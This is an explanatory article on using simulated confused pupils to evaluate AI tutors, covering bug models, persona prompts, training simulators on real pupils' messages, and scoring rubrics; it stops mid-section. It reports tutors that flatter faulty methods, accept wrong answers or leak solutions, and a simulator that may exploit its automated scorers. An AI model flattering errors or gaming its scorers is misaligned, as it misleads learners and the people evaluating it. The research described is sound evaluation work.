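# Simulated struggling students as a test of AI assistants

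## What is a simulated struggling student, and why test an assistant with one?

A simulated student is a computer program that plays the learner in a conversation. Researchers and companies use simulated students to see how an AI assistant treats somebody who is confused, often before real learners use the assistant. The idea predates chatbots. *Two Pseudo-Students* (VanLehn, 1990) described programs that worked through school textbooks so that lesson designers could see where pupils would go wrong. Today the program is usually a large language model, like the assistant it talks to, instructed to play a child or an undergraduate with a particular misconception. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes simulation from student modelling, in which software estimates what a learner knows but never speaks as one.

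### One wrong subtraction and three replies

Suppose a pupil works out 182 − 125 and gets 63 instead of 57. In each column, the pupil subtracted the smaller digit from the larger: 5 − 2 is 3, 8 − 2 is 6, and 1 − 1 is 0. The pupil didn't realize that the 2 on top is too small and needs ten more from the next column, a step that schools call borrowing or regrouping. The pupil types this working into an AI assistant and asks whether 63 is right.

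A good reply might ask which number the pupil subtracted from which in the ones column. If the pupil says "the 2 from the 5, because 5 is bigger", that reveals the rule behind the error, and the assistant can then ask whether someone with 2 counters could give away 5. A weaker reply might only state that the answer is 57, which is correct but wouldn't prevent the same mistake on the next problem. A worse reply would praise the neat column work and ask the pupil to solve 364 − 178 by the same method. With a teacher's approval, the pupil would then repeat the error and get 214 instead of 186.

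The pupil's rule is a *misconception*, a stable wrong belief or procedure that produces predictable errors. In *Repair Theory* (1980), Brown and VanLehn listed dozens of these for subtraction alone, drawing on the written work of thousands of pupils. They called them bugs, and named this one Smaller-From-Larger. A bug predicts the digits of a wrong answer. For example, a pupil who borrows without taking one off the next column would get 67 for the same problem, not 63. A slip is an unintended error that the pupil may not repeat. Brown and VanLehn attributed a bug to a pupil only when it accounted for the answers to an entire test, so a single 63 is not enough for a tutor to be sure of the cause.

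Tutoring software usually breaks a subject into *knowledge components*, small skills or facts such as borrowing from the tens, and tries to track whether a pupil has mastered each one. If "subtraction" were a single component, a pupil who gets 189 − 125 right and 182 − 125 wrong would look half competent at subtraction, when the pupil actually has one skill and lacks another. Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) warn in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* that a coarse list of components gives estimates that are consistent with each other but educationally wrong.

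The question about counters is *scaffolding*, support that makes a problem easier to start but leaves the thinking to the learner. Replying with just 57 is *answer leakage*, because it gives away what the pupil had to work out. Praising the faulty method is *compounding confusion*, because it leaves the pupil surer of a wrong rule. A large test yields thousands of replies to classify, so researchers often give the transcripts to an *LLM judge*, a language model that grades conversations against a rubric.

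Simulated students differ in whether their messages depend on the assistant's replies. A *scripted novice* sends messages that somebody wrote in advance or that a program fills in from templates. It sends the 63 first and then perhaps "I still don't get it", whatever the assistant replies. Every assistant gets the same messages, which makes comparison easy, but the novice is just as lost after the question about counters as after the bare 57. A *responsive simulator*, usually a language model, writes each message in answer to the last one. This lets the conversation progress, but the results then depend partly on how the simulator reacts.

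### What a single question misses

A current assistant will correctly answer 57 when asked for 182 − 125, but that is weak evidence about how it would treat the pupil. Adak and colleagues point out that a model that has learned to be correct will usually give the full answer, while a good tutor often withholds it.

Competence in a subject also does not guarantee good judgement of a student's work. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) tests thirteen language models on 200 undergraduate mechanics problems with program-generated student solutions. The leading models solved nearly all the problems, and every model caught nearly all the deliberate errors. Yet some models rejected correct student work in up to half of cases, on problems they had solved. *MalruleLib* (Chen, Liu and Sonkar, 2026) tests diagnosis more directly. Models see one wrong answer, much like the 63, and must predict what the same student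 would write for a problem in a different form. Three large open models solved 68.5% of problems on average but predicted the student's next answer only 49.3% of the time. Stronger models now exist, so those figures will be out of date, but they show that how well a model solves problems is not a reliable measure of how well it diagnoses a student's errors.

A test comes closer to tutoring if it shows the assistant the pupil's 63 and grades its single reply. Two of the benchmarks compared in *SIT-Eval* (2026) stop at one exchange, TutorEval with 834 questions and TutorBench with 1,490 static prompts. They therefore leave out whatever depends on how the pupil took the first reply. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Are Agents Ready to Teach?* that the same hint can help early in a conversation and do harm after the learner has failed repeatedly. For example, asking which number came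 from which is a good way to start, but asking it a fourth time may do harm if the child has already answered "I don't know" three times.

The TeachArena benchmark tests 17 models on written questions about teaching decisions and in whole conversations with a simulated learner. The models were generally capable on the written questions but fell short of professional standards when tutoring, and their ranking differed between the two tests. Some of the shortfall in tutoring may come from the simulated learner, which is itself a language model, rather than from the tutors.

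A test can also start from a real lesson. *TutorMoments* (2026), from the non-profit AI institute Ai2, uses transcripts of one-to-one mathematics tutoring with American children in grades 2 to 7. Experienced teachers marked the moments when the tutor had to choose between making the problem easier and pushing for harder thinking. The software cuts the transcript there, and a language model takes over as tutor for five turns with a simulated student. The seven models tended to help too much when told only to tutor well. All seven scored higher when the prompt spelled out the choice, so the results depend on the prompt as well as the model.

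### Who must know what

The test works only if the two sides know different things. The simulated pupil must have the wrong rule and not the right one. The assistant must know how subtraction works, but know nothing about the pupil except what the pupil writes. If the assistant were told in its instructions that this child takes the smaller digit from the larger, it would have nothing left to diagnose. If the simulated pupil could read the model answer, it might reach 57 after any hint, even an unhelpful one.

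To evaluate *DeepTutor* (2026), a tutoring system for university-level material, its designers gave the simulator the learner's profile and a description of how each gap would show itself. Only the judge received the correct understanding, and the tutor received none of this information. TeachArena separates information in a similar way and also uses a checking model to reject any learner reply that contradicts the assigned profile before the tutor sees it.

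It is easy to hide the profile from the assistant by leaving it out of the prompt, but much harder to keep the simulator from using the right method, which the model has already learned. Yuan and colleagues call this the competence paradox: a model trained to be broadly capable cannot genuinely "unknow" how to subtract. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) describes a simulated third-grader called Raphael, who has the same rule as the pupil above and gets 351 for 325 − 74. A teacher asked how many apples would be left after taking 30 from 325. Raphael's rule gives 315, but the program gave the correct answer, 295.

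### Reasons for using an artificial learner

VanLehn argued for simulated students in 1990 because testing teaching on human students is slow and expensive. Human testing can begin only when every detail of the lesson is ready, so a basic fault wastes a good deal of work before anyone finds it. Engineers, by contrast, simulate a circuit while it is still a draft, VanLehn observed. Yuan and colleagues add that human studies must also handle informed consent and privacy, and that some participants drop out, and not at random.

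Even with an unlimited budget, an experimenter couldn't test two assistants on the same child in the same state, because the first assistant's explanation of borrowing would change how the child responds to the second. A simulated student can start again from 63 as often as the experimenter likes. *MisconceptDialogue* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, 2026) used this to hold the simulated student fixed across more than 5,000 dialogues while varying only what the tutor knew about the error. An experimenter can also return to the middle of a conversation, change one reply and continue from there.

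One condition in that study gave the tutor a deliberately wrong diagnosis, like telling the assistant that our pupil borrows but forgets to reduce the next column. Lee and colleagues say that nobody could responsibly do this to real struggling students. An unproven assistant can also do real harm. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, reported on two studies of AI tutors. There were hints in one that a little practice with AI might help struggling middle-school pupils in mathematics. In the other, an AI assistant undermined college students' engagement and hurt their grades.

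These are good reasons to simulate students, but they are not evidence that a simulation is accurate. Lee and colleagues state that their results do not establish that real students learn, and Ai2 makes the same reservation about its own scores. *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (2026) distinguishes between whether a change to a tutor alters the help that students receive and whether the altered help improves their learning. Simulated students can provide evidence about the first question, but answering the second requires testing real people.

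### Other uses, and why they need other students

Simulated students have uses besides testing assistants. Teachers practise on them, and developers use their responses as a training signal for AI tutors. Test-makers try out exam questions on them to estimate difficulty before real candidates sit the exam. In some classrooms, children learn by teaching an artificial classmate.

These jobs place conflicting demands on a simulated student, so success in one is poor evidence of fitness for another. Raphael was built for teachers to practise drawing out a child's thinking, and his profile therefore forbids learning. If the teacher explains borrowing, Raphael may follow along for a moment but must then go back to the old method. This would make him useless for testing whether an assistant's explanation works, since the best and the worst explanation would both fail. A simulator used for exam questions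 needs the right mix of correct and incorrect answers and may never have to hold a conversation. In *Methods for Evaluating Simulated Learners* (2015), Koedinger, Matsuda and colleagues matched separate evaluation methods to four different goals for simulated learners.

### Does it respond to help as a real learner would?

Testing an assistant this way works only if the simulated pupil responds realistically to what the assistant says. When the assistant asks about the ones column, a realistic pupil would say something revealing and might then begin to doubt the rule. If the assistant just gives the answer, "57", the pupil would probably accept it and make the same kind of error on the next problem. If the assistant praises the method, the pupil would hold to it more firmly. VanLehn also cites evidence that real pupils' bugs often return after teaching that seemed to have cured them. If the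 simulated pupil drops the rule and gets everything right after all three replies, the best and worst assistants get the same score.

*Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026), by Heejin Do, Shashank Sonkar and Mrinmaya Sachan, compares how simulated students respond to feedback on their actual misconception, to feedback on a different misconception, and to being told only that their answer is wrong. The simulated students corrected themselves at similarly high rates in all three cases. They wrote like students but treated any sign of disapproval as a cue to solve the problem properly.

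A simulated student can have this problem even when its wording is fluent and childlike, and researchers have often not checked carefully. *Simulating Students with Large Language Models* (Marquez-Carpintero, Lopez-Sellers and Cazorla, 2025) cites an earlier review in which almost half of the studies from 2010 to 2019 did not formally validate their simulated learners. Education Week (2025) reported on a study of 11 language models. Ekaterina Kochmar, a co-author of the study, asked whether one can trust such models to simulate specific types of students and concluded "in many cases, no". *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Alexander Scarlatos and colleagues, 2026) states that without thorough verification of the simulated students, it is difficult to tell whether the systems that developers build with them are reliable.

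VanLehn had set the same condition in 1990 and tried to meet it. One of the pseudo-students, a program called Sierra, learned subtraction from two American textbooks, and VanLehn compared its bugs with those of 1,147 children learning from the same books. Sierra reproduced between 52% and 85% of the children's bugs, depending on the counting method. But it learned only from worked examples and exercises and ignored explanations in words, so even this large comparison could not show how such a pupil would interpret a tutor's reply.

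## How is a simulated student built?

A program that plays a confused pupil needs something to stop it from giving the right answer. The oldest simulated students contained only a wrong rule, so they had no right method to use. Later developers wrote scripts for the students to follow. Today most developers use a language model that could easily solve the problem, and they hold it back by giving it a description of the pupil or a real pupil's records, or by training it on messages that real pupils wrote.

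### Programs that follow a wrong rule

In the 1970s John Seely Brown and Richard Burton showed that a program can reproduce a child's wrong arithmetic exactly. Their best-known paper on this appeared in 1978. An earlier one, *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977), describes a boy whose mistakes followed a rule, though his teacher thought they were random. Whenever a column added up to ten or more, he wrote down the 1 he should have carried and left out the other digit. One word problem asked how far a family would travel in all if it had covered 2,975 miles and had 1,828 to go. He was right to add the numbers but got 3,191 instead of 4,803. The teacher saw only the answer and assumed he had trouble with word problems too.

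To simulate such a pupil, a programmer breaks correct arithmetic into small procedures and replaces one of them with a faulty version. Brown and colleagues arranged these procedures in what they called a procedural network. For our subtraction pupil, the faulty version takes the smaller digit in each column from the larger. The program then gets 63 for 182 − 125 and 364 for 503 − 267 (the right answer is 236) every time.

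Somebody had to find each bug before a program could imitate it. Brown and VanLehn called their catalogue ad hoc by design, because they had described the bugs in the most open-ended and powerful language they could find. The catalogue could explain a pupil's errors only as combinations of bugs already on the list. With Repair Theory, they tried to derive the bugs instead. They deleted a piece of the correct procedure, as if the child had never learned it. The child then gets stuck on some problems, for example when the next step is to take one off a 0. They assumed that the child improvises a repair, perhaps by skipping the step, and added filters to rule out repairs that no child would try. They hoped to predict bugs in skills nobody had yet analysed, but admitted that their method of deleting pieces was still inadequate.

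Orey and Burton (1992), in *The Trouble With Error Patterns*, noted that programs for diagnosing subtraction errors failed on about half of the children. Some of those children may have made slips, switched between rules, or used a rule that nobody had listed. Pupils simulated from the catalogue of known rules would represent only the more consistent half of such a class.

A simulated student whose bug never changes also cannot learn. In the 1990s, VanLehn, Stellan Ohlsson and Rod Nason described what a fuller simulated student would do. As Spoelstra and Sklar (2008) summarize it, the program takes in the student's prior knowledge and the teaching the student receives, and it outputs the student's behaviour during the lesson and knowledge afterwards. VanLehn and the others thought such a program could be used to train teachers, give learners a simulated peer and design lessons.

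Sierra, the program that VanLehn compared with 1,147 children, already worked roughly like this. It explained as much of each textbook example as it could with its current procedure and found the smallest remaining gap. It then generalized from the gaps in several examples and added the result to its procedure. When the examples allowed more than one generalization, Sierra copied itself and pursued each one, so a single textbook could produce many different simulated pupils. The two textbooks together yielded 63 distinct procedures.

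SimStudent (2007) and the Apprentice Learner (2016) learn from interaction as well as from a fixed set of textbook examples. They learn if-then rules, which a researcher can read and check. Koedinger and colleagues list four purposes for SimStudent: developing a precise theory of learning, comparing ways of teaching, building tutoring software, and giving children a simulated student to teach.

This took a lot of work. VanLehn had to write out both the lessons and the pupil's knowledge of arithmetic notation in a formal language, and he called Sierra slow and unfriendly. According to Marquez-Carpintero and colleagues, developers of such models had to anticipate and catalogue every error a student might make. A program for subtraction doesn't work for fractions, and Yuan and colleagues add that the approach scales poorly to open-ended subjects, where a complete list of rules is hard to define.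 The rules also produce only answers, not the sentences a chat assistant needs to reply to.

### Scripts and templates

The easiest simulated student to build is a scripted novice, whose sentences a person writes by hand. A template such as "I got ___ for ___. Is that right?" saves most of the writing. If a program fills in the blanks by applying the student's faulty rule, one template yields thousands of messages, each with exactly the error that rule produces.

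The writer can make the novice's lines depend partly on the assistant's replies by adding branches, such as one line for when the assistant gives the solution and another for when it asks a question. But the program then has to recognize which case applies, and it still has no line for a reply that nobody foresaw.

### A language model told to play the pupil

A language model can respond to anything the assistant writes, in almost any subject, and nobody has to write rules for it first. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* gives the general form:

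$$\hat{s}_i \sim M(s \mid s_{<i},\; t_{\le i},\; q,\; P)$$

Here $\hat{s}_i$ is the simulated student's next message and $M$ is the language model. The model's input is the student's earlier messages ($s_{<i}$), the tutor's messages up to and including the latest one ($t_{\le i}$), the problem ($q$) and the developer's prompt ($P$). The sign ~ means that the program draws the message at random, with likelier messages drawn more often. The simulated student may therefore react differently to the same hint if an experimenter runs the same conversation twice.

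The formula has no separate term for what the student knows. A bug program stores the pupil's rule and applies it to every column. A language model has only the prompt, the conversation and what it learned in training, which includes how to subtract. A developer can make it behave like a pupil by changing the prompt $P$ or the model $M$.

Changing the prompt is much easier. One for our pupil might read:

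> You are eight years old and are chatting with a maths helper. In every column you take the smaller digit from the larger one, whichever is on top, so you think that 182 − 125 is 63. You have never learned to borrow. Write one or two short sentences, as a child would. Explain your working only if the helper asks. Keep to your method until the helper gives you a good reason to doubt it.

The last sentence is the hardest to get right because the model has to work out what an eight-year-old would accept as a good reason, and a model that can subtract may treat almost any hint as one. If the developer forbids any change of mind, no explanation can help the simulated student, which is the same problem as with Raphael.

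Developers often add examples and background to a simulated student's prompt. GPTeach, which new teaching assistants use to practise for programming courses, gives each simulated student a background, a misconception and a mood. Its prompts also include excerpts from real conversations. Yuan and colleagues report that GPTeach's students still sometimes solved the coding problems too quickly.

*Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* compares several kinds of prompt on real tutoring conversations. The simplest gave a few guidelines on how students behave. Others added ratings of the student's personality, a summary of how the student behaved, or a similar conversation as an example. Another used a reasoning model and described how its messages would be graded. The ratings, the summary and the choice of example all drew on the conversation that the simulator was supposed to reproduce, and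 someone testing a new assistant would have no such conversation. The paper acknowledges this leak and treats the summary as an upper limit on what prompting can do.

### Profiles, ability estimates and past work

Personality profiles usually rate a student on the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They can make pupils sound different. For example, an anxious child might write "63??" and a confident one "its 63, easy". But the profiles don't specify how a student handles borrowing in subtraction, so the model has to make up the mistakes.

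A knowledge profile lists skills and marks each one as, for example, mastered, confused or unknown. For our pupil, single-digit subtraction is mastered and borrowing is unknown. This profile still doesn't determine the pupil's wrong answer, since another child who can't borrow might write 0 in the ones column and get 60. Profiles in Generative Students, a system that answers multiple-choice questions to help test-writers find bad questions, can be more specific. They can name two concepts that the student can't tell apart, which makes the student more likely to pick some wrong options than others.

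Developers can also set how often the student should be right. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question on a common scale. In its simplest version, a student of ability $\theta$ answers a question of difficulty $b$ correctly with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}$$

This gives 50% when ability and difficulty are equal and about 27% when the question is one unit harder. Agent4Edu, which generates artificial answer records for adaptive learning software, takes such estimates from real learners' data and adds a memory that fades over time.

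Our pupil follows the Smaller-From-Larger rule, which gives wrong answers on all problems that need borrowing and no others. A simulator could match the pupil's overall score with random errors, but a tutor would then have no rule to discover. Adak and colleagues also warn that a simulator's accuracy may be realistic on average even though its errors, reasoning and dialogue are not.

*Who Am I?* (Duan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) derives each profile from a real student's past work instead of inventing it. The data come from 670 students on a mathematics platform, where they answer multiple-choice questions and can ask a human tutor for help in a chat. The dataset contains 1,775 conversations and 66,705 answers. Before each conversation, a language model reads up to eight of the student's most recent answers and three previous conversations. It then writes a profile in five parts: the share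 of correct answers on each skill, how the student's knowledge is changing, recurring mistakes, habits in conversation, and writing style. One student's profile records one correct answer out of three on squares and cubes, and short, informal messages with phrases such as "am i correct".

These records mark each multiple-choice answer only as right or wrong. They would show that our pupil fails at borrowing but not that the pupil answered 63, so evidence of the rule the pupil followed would have to come from the earlier chats.

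Some developers keep the student's knowledge outside the language model. MATHVC, a virtual classroom for middle-school mathematics, stores a list of the quantities and relationships that each simulated pupil understands or misunderstands. If the model drafts a message about a quantity not on the pupil's list, a controller blocks it or requests another draft. HypoCompass, in which novice programmers help a simulated student debug code, instead restricts the model's role, letting it complete code but allowing only the human to suggest what is causing the bug.

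### Training on real students' messages

Fine-tuning changes the model itself. For *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, the researchers used 1,147 real conversations between middle-school pupils and human tutors on Eedi, an online mathematics platform. The training software goes through the pupils' messages one at a time. It gives the model everything that came before the message, checks how probable the model considered the pupil's actual words, and adjusts the model to make them more probable. Over all conversations $n$ and messages $i$, it minimizes

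$$L = -\sum_{n}\sum_{i} \log M(s_i^n \mid s_{<i}^n,\; t_{\le i}^n,\; q^n,\; P^n)$$

If a pupil wrote "63" and the model gave that message a probability of 0.1, the message adds 2.3 to the total. At a probability of 0.5, it would add only 0.7.

The model picks up how pupils write in this way, but the formula does not distinguish an "ok" from a wrong answer that reveals a misconception. The researchers therefore added a second round of training, called preference optimization, which has four steps:

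1. The fine-tuned model writes several candidate replies for each point where a pupil spoke.
2. Automatic measures score each candidate on how closely it resembles the real reply, for example whether it is also wrong and contains the same error.
3. The software pairs up candidates for the same point and marks the higher-scoring one as preferred. It drops pairs with similar scores, and it ignores the first five turns of each conversation, where pupils are hardest to predict.
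4. Training makes the preferred reply more probable relative to the other one.

Language models do some of the scoring, so a simulator can learn to exploit their mistakes without becoming more like a pupil. The researchers warn of this and recommend that human experts check the results.

Duan and colleagues form their pairs differently, to train the simulator to follow its profile. They take a student's real message and have the simulator reply at the same point using the profile of another student, whose record is clearly different on a skill the problem requires. Suppose our pupil wrote "63". With the profile of a child who can borrow, the simulator might write "57". If that reply differs enough from the real one, it becomes the rejected half of the pair, and the simulator learns that "63" is the better reply for our pupil.

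They also train the model that writes the profiles. It writes several profiles from the same history, and each is scored by how probable it makes the student's real messages in the next conversation. Training then favours the higher-scoring profiles. For the student with one correct answer out of three on squares and cubes, the model wrote before training that there was no recurring misconception, and after training that the student had an unstable grasp of square numbers. The later profile is more useful to a simulator, but profiles are scored only on prediction, so a higher-scoring one does not necessarily describe the student's beliefs more accurately.

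After all this training, a small open model (Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters) made the same type of conversational move as the real student in 64% of turns. The same model reached 60% after ordinary fine-tuning on students' raw histories, and GPT-5.4, a much more capable model, reached at most 50% with prompting alone. When the real student made an error, the fully trained simulator made the same error 15% of the time, compared with 11% after ordinary fine-tuning.

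Duan and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed, using one split of the data. Without the preference training and the training of the profile writer, the share of matching errors fell from 15% to 11.5%. It fell to 13.5% when only the parts of the profile about knowledge were left out, and to 14.2% when only those about behaviour were. These last two differences are small for a single split, so they are only weak evidence that each half of the profile contributes to realistic errors.

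Even the best version reproduced only about one error in seven, and its task was easier than playing a student in a test of a new assistant. For each prediction, the simulator had the real conversation up to that point, including the real student's messages. In a test, it would have to continue from its own earlier messages and respond to a tutor the real student never met. Duan and colleagues leave such fully simulated conversations to future work.

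### Stating what the student knows

Two developers can both describe a simulated student as a "struggling third-grader" and mean very different things. Yuan and colleagues therefore want every developer to publish an *epistemic state specification*. It describes which knowledge, strategies and resources the simulated student can use at a given moment, what causes its systematic errors, and whether and how its knowledge changes. They define five levels, with a checklist for each level above the lowest. Yuan and colleagues assigned levels to GPTeach, HypoCompass, Agent4Edu, MATHVC and Generative Students; the other placements below follow from their definitions.

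| Level | What the developer must show | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| E0, unspecified | Nothing | A model told only to "act like a struggling student" |
| E1, static bounded | What the student does not know, and which part of the system enforces this | The persona prompt above; a scripted novice with a stated gap; GPTeach; HypoCompass |
| E2, curriculum-indexed | A variable for the student's progress, what updates it, and how behaviour depends on it | Agent4Edu |
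| E3, misconception-structured | A list of misconceptions, the mechanism that turns them into errors, and the same error on equivalent problems | MATHVC; Generative Students; Sierra and SimStudent |
| E4, calibrated or learned | Human data behind the student's knowledge and learning, successful prediction of real students' later responses, and matching learning curves | None of these systems in full |

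A system may claim a level only if it also meets the requirements of all the lower ones, which makes some systems hard to classify. A simple bug program has a named misconception and an exact mechanism for producing errors, as E3 requires, but it fails E2 because it never learns. Generative Students is classed as E3 even though Yuan and colleagues describe no way for its profiles to change. Fine-tuned simulators learn from human data, as E4 requires, but their developers may be unable to meet E1's requirement to name something the student does not know.

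Duan and colleagues' simulator also does not fit a single level. Its record of each skill changes as the student answers more questions, which fits E2, and the researchers tested its predictions against real students, which is part of E4. They did not show that a misconception in the profile produces the same error across equivalent problems, as E3 requires. Readers therefore learn little about a system from its level unless the developer also publishes the details behind it.

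For the subtraction pupil, those details might look like this:

| Part | Specification |
|---|---|
| Can use | Single-digit subtraction, addition, and lining up columns. Gets 189 − 125 right. |
| Cannot use | Borrowing, or checking a subtraction by adding back. |
| Cause of errors | Takes the smaller digit from the larger in every column. |
| Possible states | Sure of the rule, doubtful, or able to borrow. Starts out sure. |
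| What changes the state | Seeing that nobody can give away 5 counters out of 2 makes the pupil doubtful. A doubtful pupil who then works through an explanation of borrowing can borrow, except across a zero. Praise for the old method makes a doubtful pupil sure again. |
| What does not | Being told "57", or "that's wrong" without a reason. |
| Next session | The old rule may come back. |

The entry about adding back covers something a prompt can easily leave open. A pupil who thought to check the answer that way would get 125 + 63 = 188 and find the mistake without help. The persona prompt above does not say whether the pupil can do this, so the model may do it in one conversation and not in the next.

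A specification also needs something to enforce it, and Yuan and colleagues concede that prompts are fragile. A more reliable design would have an ordinary program track the pupil's state and work out every answer, and use a language model only for the wording. The program would still need to determine whether the assistant's message showed the pupil why the rule fails. This requires interpreting language, so another language model would probably have to do it, and any misjudgement would make the pupil learn too easily or not at all.

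If this pupil made the same error on equivalent problems, the design would reach E3. But the entries on what changes the pupil's mind are plausible guesses, and they largely determine which assistant does well in the test. Yuan and colleagues have not tested their framework experimentally, so there is no evidence yet on how much harm such guesses do. To reach E4, the developer would have to replace the guesses with records of how children who really have this bug respond to each kind of help.

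## How are diagnosis, correction and compounding confusion scored?

After the simulated pupil sends 63 and the assistant replies, researchers score whether the assistant found the mistake, whether it helped the pupil fix it, and whether it left the pupil more confused. They can often judge diagnosis from the wording of the reply, but whether the reply helped or confused the pupil shows mainly in what the pupil does next.

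### Finding the mistake

Maurya, Srivatsa and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation*, combined the criteria of earlier studies into eight questions about a tutor's reply. Two of them concern diagnosis. For *mistake identification*, graders judge whether the tutor recognized that there is a mistake. For *mistake location*, they judge whether the reply points to a genuine mistake and shows where it is. They answer "yes", "to some extent" or "no". "Not quite, try again" identifies our pupil's mistake without locating it, while "Look at the ones column again" does both.

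Neither reply shows that the assistant knows why the pupil wrote 63. *Sherpa* (2026) sets a stricter standard for feedback on a student's attempt. The tutor passes only if it identifies a specific part as correct, incorrect or missing and explains why.

Maurya and colleagues had people grade 1,596 replies to 192 mathematics conversations. GPT-4, a leading model at the time, identified the pupil's mistake in 94% of its replies and located it in 84%, compared with 76% and 63% for expert human tutors. Replies score higher on these questions when they point out the error, but an expert may prefer to ask about it first, so the results don't prove that GPT-4 understood the pupils better.

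A tutor must also recognize correct work that looks unusual. Suppose another pupil adds 5 to both numbers and works out 187 − 130 = 57. Calling this valid method wrong would be *over-rejection*, and accepting the first pupil's wrong answer of 63 would be *over-validation*. *Confirming Correct, Missing the Rest* (Yasir, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured both rates on 516 half-finished logic proofs from a university course. Seven models from 2024 and 2025 each played a student and proposed the next step, then judged their own proposals as a tutor. The researchers had mapped every valid step in advance, so they knew which judgements were right.

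All seven models reliably recognized steps that led straight towards the conclusion. On other steps they erred in different directions:

| Model | Valid but indirect steps rejected | Incorrect steps accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 13% | 71% |
| GPT-4.1 | 39% | 29% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91% | 6% |

Gemini accepted most unusual steps and Llama rejected most of them, so reporting only how often a model accepts wrong steps, or only how often it rejects correct ones, would make one of these models look good at diagnosis. Giving the models more of the expert's solution made almost no difference. Each model graded steps it had proposed itself, so it may have accepted a wrong step for the same reason it proposed it. The models could accept real students' errors less often.

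A vague reply can also score well by luck. "Check your ones column" suits both a pupil who wrote 63 and one who wrote 60, though they have different misconceptions. To test whether an assistant uses the error, an evaluator can change only the error and see whether the reply changes.

Borchers and Shou (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match Tutoring System Adaptivity?*, tried a simpler version that removes information instead of swapping it. They took 75 moments from sessions in which children solved equations with tutoring software and a parent's help, and asked three models from 2024 what the tutor should say. Then they deleted one item at a time from the prompt, such as the child's wrong steps or the skills involved. They converted each reply into a list of numbers, using a method that gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings. They then tested whether the replies with and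 without the item differed by more than chance.

Only one of the 15 combinations of model and item gave a significant difference: Llama 3 70B's replies changed when the child's wrong steps were missing (p = 0.035). With 15 tests at the usual 5% threshold, one such result is about what chance would produce. The study therefore gives little evidence that these models adapted to the error. However, the test could have missed such adaptation, because the chat between parent and child stayed in the prompt and could still mention the mistake.

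### Helping the pupil to fix it

Three more of Maurya and colleagues' questions concern correction. *Providing guidance* covers whether the reply gives a correct and relevant hint, explanation or example, and *actionability* covers whether the student can tell what to do next. *Revealing of the answer* measures answer leakage. GPT-4 gave good guidance in 76% of its replies but revealed the answer in 47%. Novice human tutors revealed it in only 20%, but just 12% of their replies gave good guidance and 2% made the next step clear. Many were short and vague, like "this is a good try". A low leakage rate is therefore good only if the tutor also helps the student.

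These ratings describe only the reply. With a responsive simulator, a tester can also measure the reply's effect by comparing the pupil's success before and after tutoring. If the simulated pupil solves 182 − 125 in one attempt out of ten before the conversation and in seven out of ten afterwards, its success rate has risen by 60 percentage points. But an assistant that writes "57" could raise it by 90 points, because the pupil only has to copy the answer. The tester must therefore report the share of conversations in which the assistant leaked the answer alongside the improvement. Adak and colleagues report that when Dinucu-Jianu and others (2025) trained tutors on simulated students, rewarding immediate success led to more leakage, and stricter teaching rules lowered short-term success.

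Testing the pupil on a new problem, such as 364 − 178, prevents it from succeeding by copying an earlier answer. A correct answer still may not be evidence that the assistant helped, because the simulator might have been able to subtract all along.

Macina, Daheim and colleagues (2025), in *MathTutorBench*, tested solving and teaching side by side. They trained a small model to score tutors' replies, then counted how often it preferred an AI tutor's reply to the one a human teacher had given at the same point. These are some of their results for models from 2024:

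| Model | Word problems solved | Reply preferred to the teacher's | The same, in longer conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 88% | 6% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 50% | 46% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60% | 64% | 45% |
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 94% | 64% | 66% |

Llama 3.2 3B, a small general model, was much worse at mathematics than Qwen2.5-Math but far better at replying to students. Macina and colleagues describe a trade-off between the two skills, but LearnLM, a Google model specialized for tutoring, shows that a model can have both. The safer conclusion is that solving ability is a poor guide to teaching ability. The scores also reflect a particular idea of good teaching, because the scoring model was trained to favour questions and hints over telling. *From Solver to Tutor* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that leading models excelled at tasks with checkable solutions but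 struggled to apply teaching principles.

### Making the confusion worse

An assistant can compound a pupil's confusion over several replies that each look harmless, so scoring this requires a label for the whole conversation. The misconception was *addressed* if the assistant challenged the wrong rule and the pupil stopped relying on it. It *persisted* if the pupil kept the rule and was no surer of it than before. It was *reinforced* if the assistant's replies gave the pupil new reason to trust the rule.

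These labels depend on how the student reacts, which messages scripted in advance cannot show. *SAFETUTORS* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) used an LLM judge to decide whether the student's misconception shrank over conversations in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Even the best models scored only about 25%. But a language model had written the student's messages beforehand, and in many conversations the student grew more and more insistent on getting the answer, so the low scores may partly reflect the script.

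Testers also need to separate errors that the assistant introduces from errors that it accepts. Suppose the assistant explains borrowing but doesn't say that the 8 in the tens column becomes a 7. The pupil now gets 67, and the assistant has replaced one bug with another. *DICE* (2026) calls the second kind of error false acceptance and gives the example of a tutor responding "That's correct!" to a wrong answer.

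Fact-checking the assistant's sentences would catch the faulty explanation of borrowing but can miss a reply that accepts the pupil's mistaken rule. For example, "Yes, 5 is bigger than 2, well spotted" is true but encourages the pupil to keep using the rule. A grader has to compare the reply with what the pupil believes to catch this.

Hazra and colleagues counted false or misleading content from the tutor as its own category of harm. Across ten open models, the average rate of this harm fell from 61% in single replies to 12% in conversations, while most other kinds of harm became more common. A tester who checked only facts would have concluded that the tutors improved. The size of the fall is uncertain because the two settings used different questions. The paper's most prominent figure is a rise in "pedagogical" harm from 17.7% to 77.8%. That category covers excessive trust in the AI, dependence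 on it and emotional attachment, so the figure does not measure compounding confusion.

### How an average hides the failure

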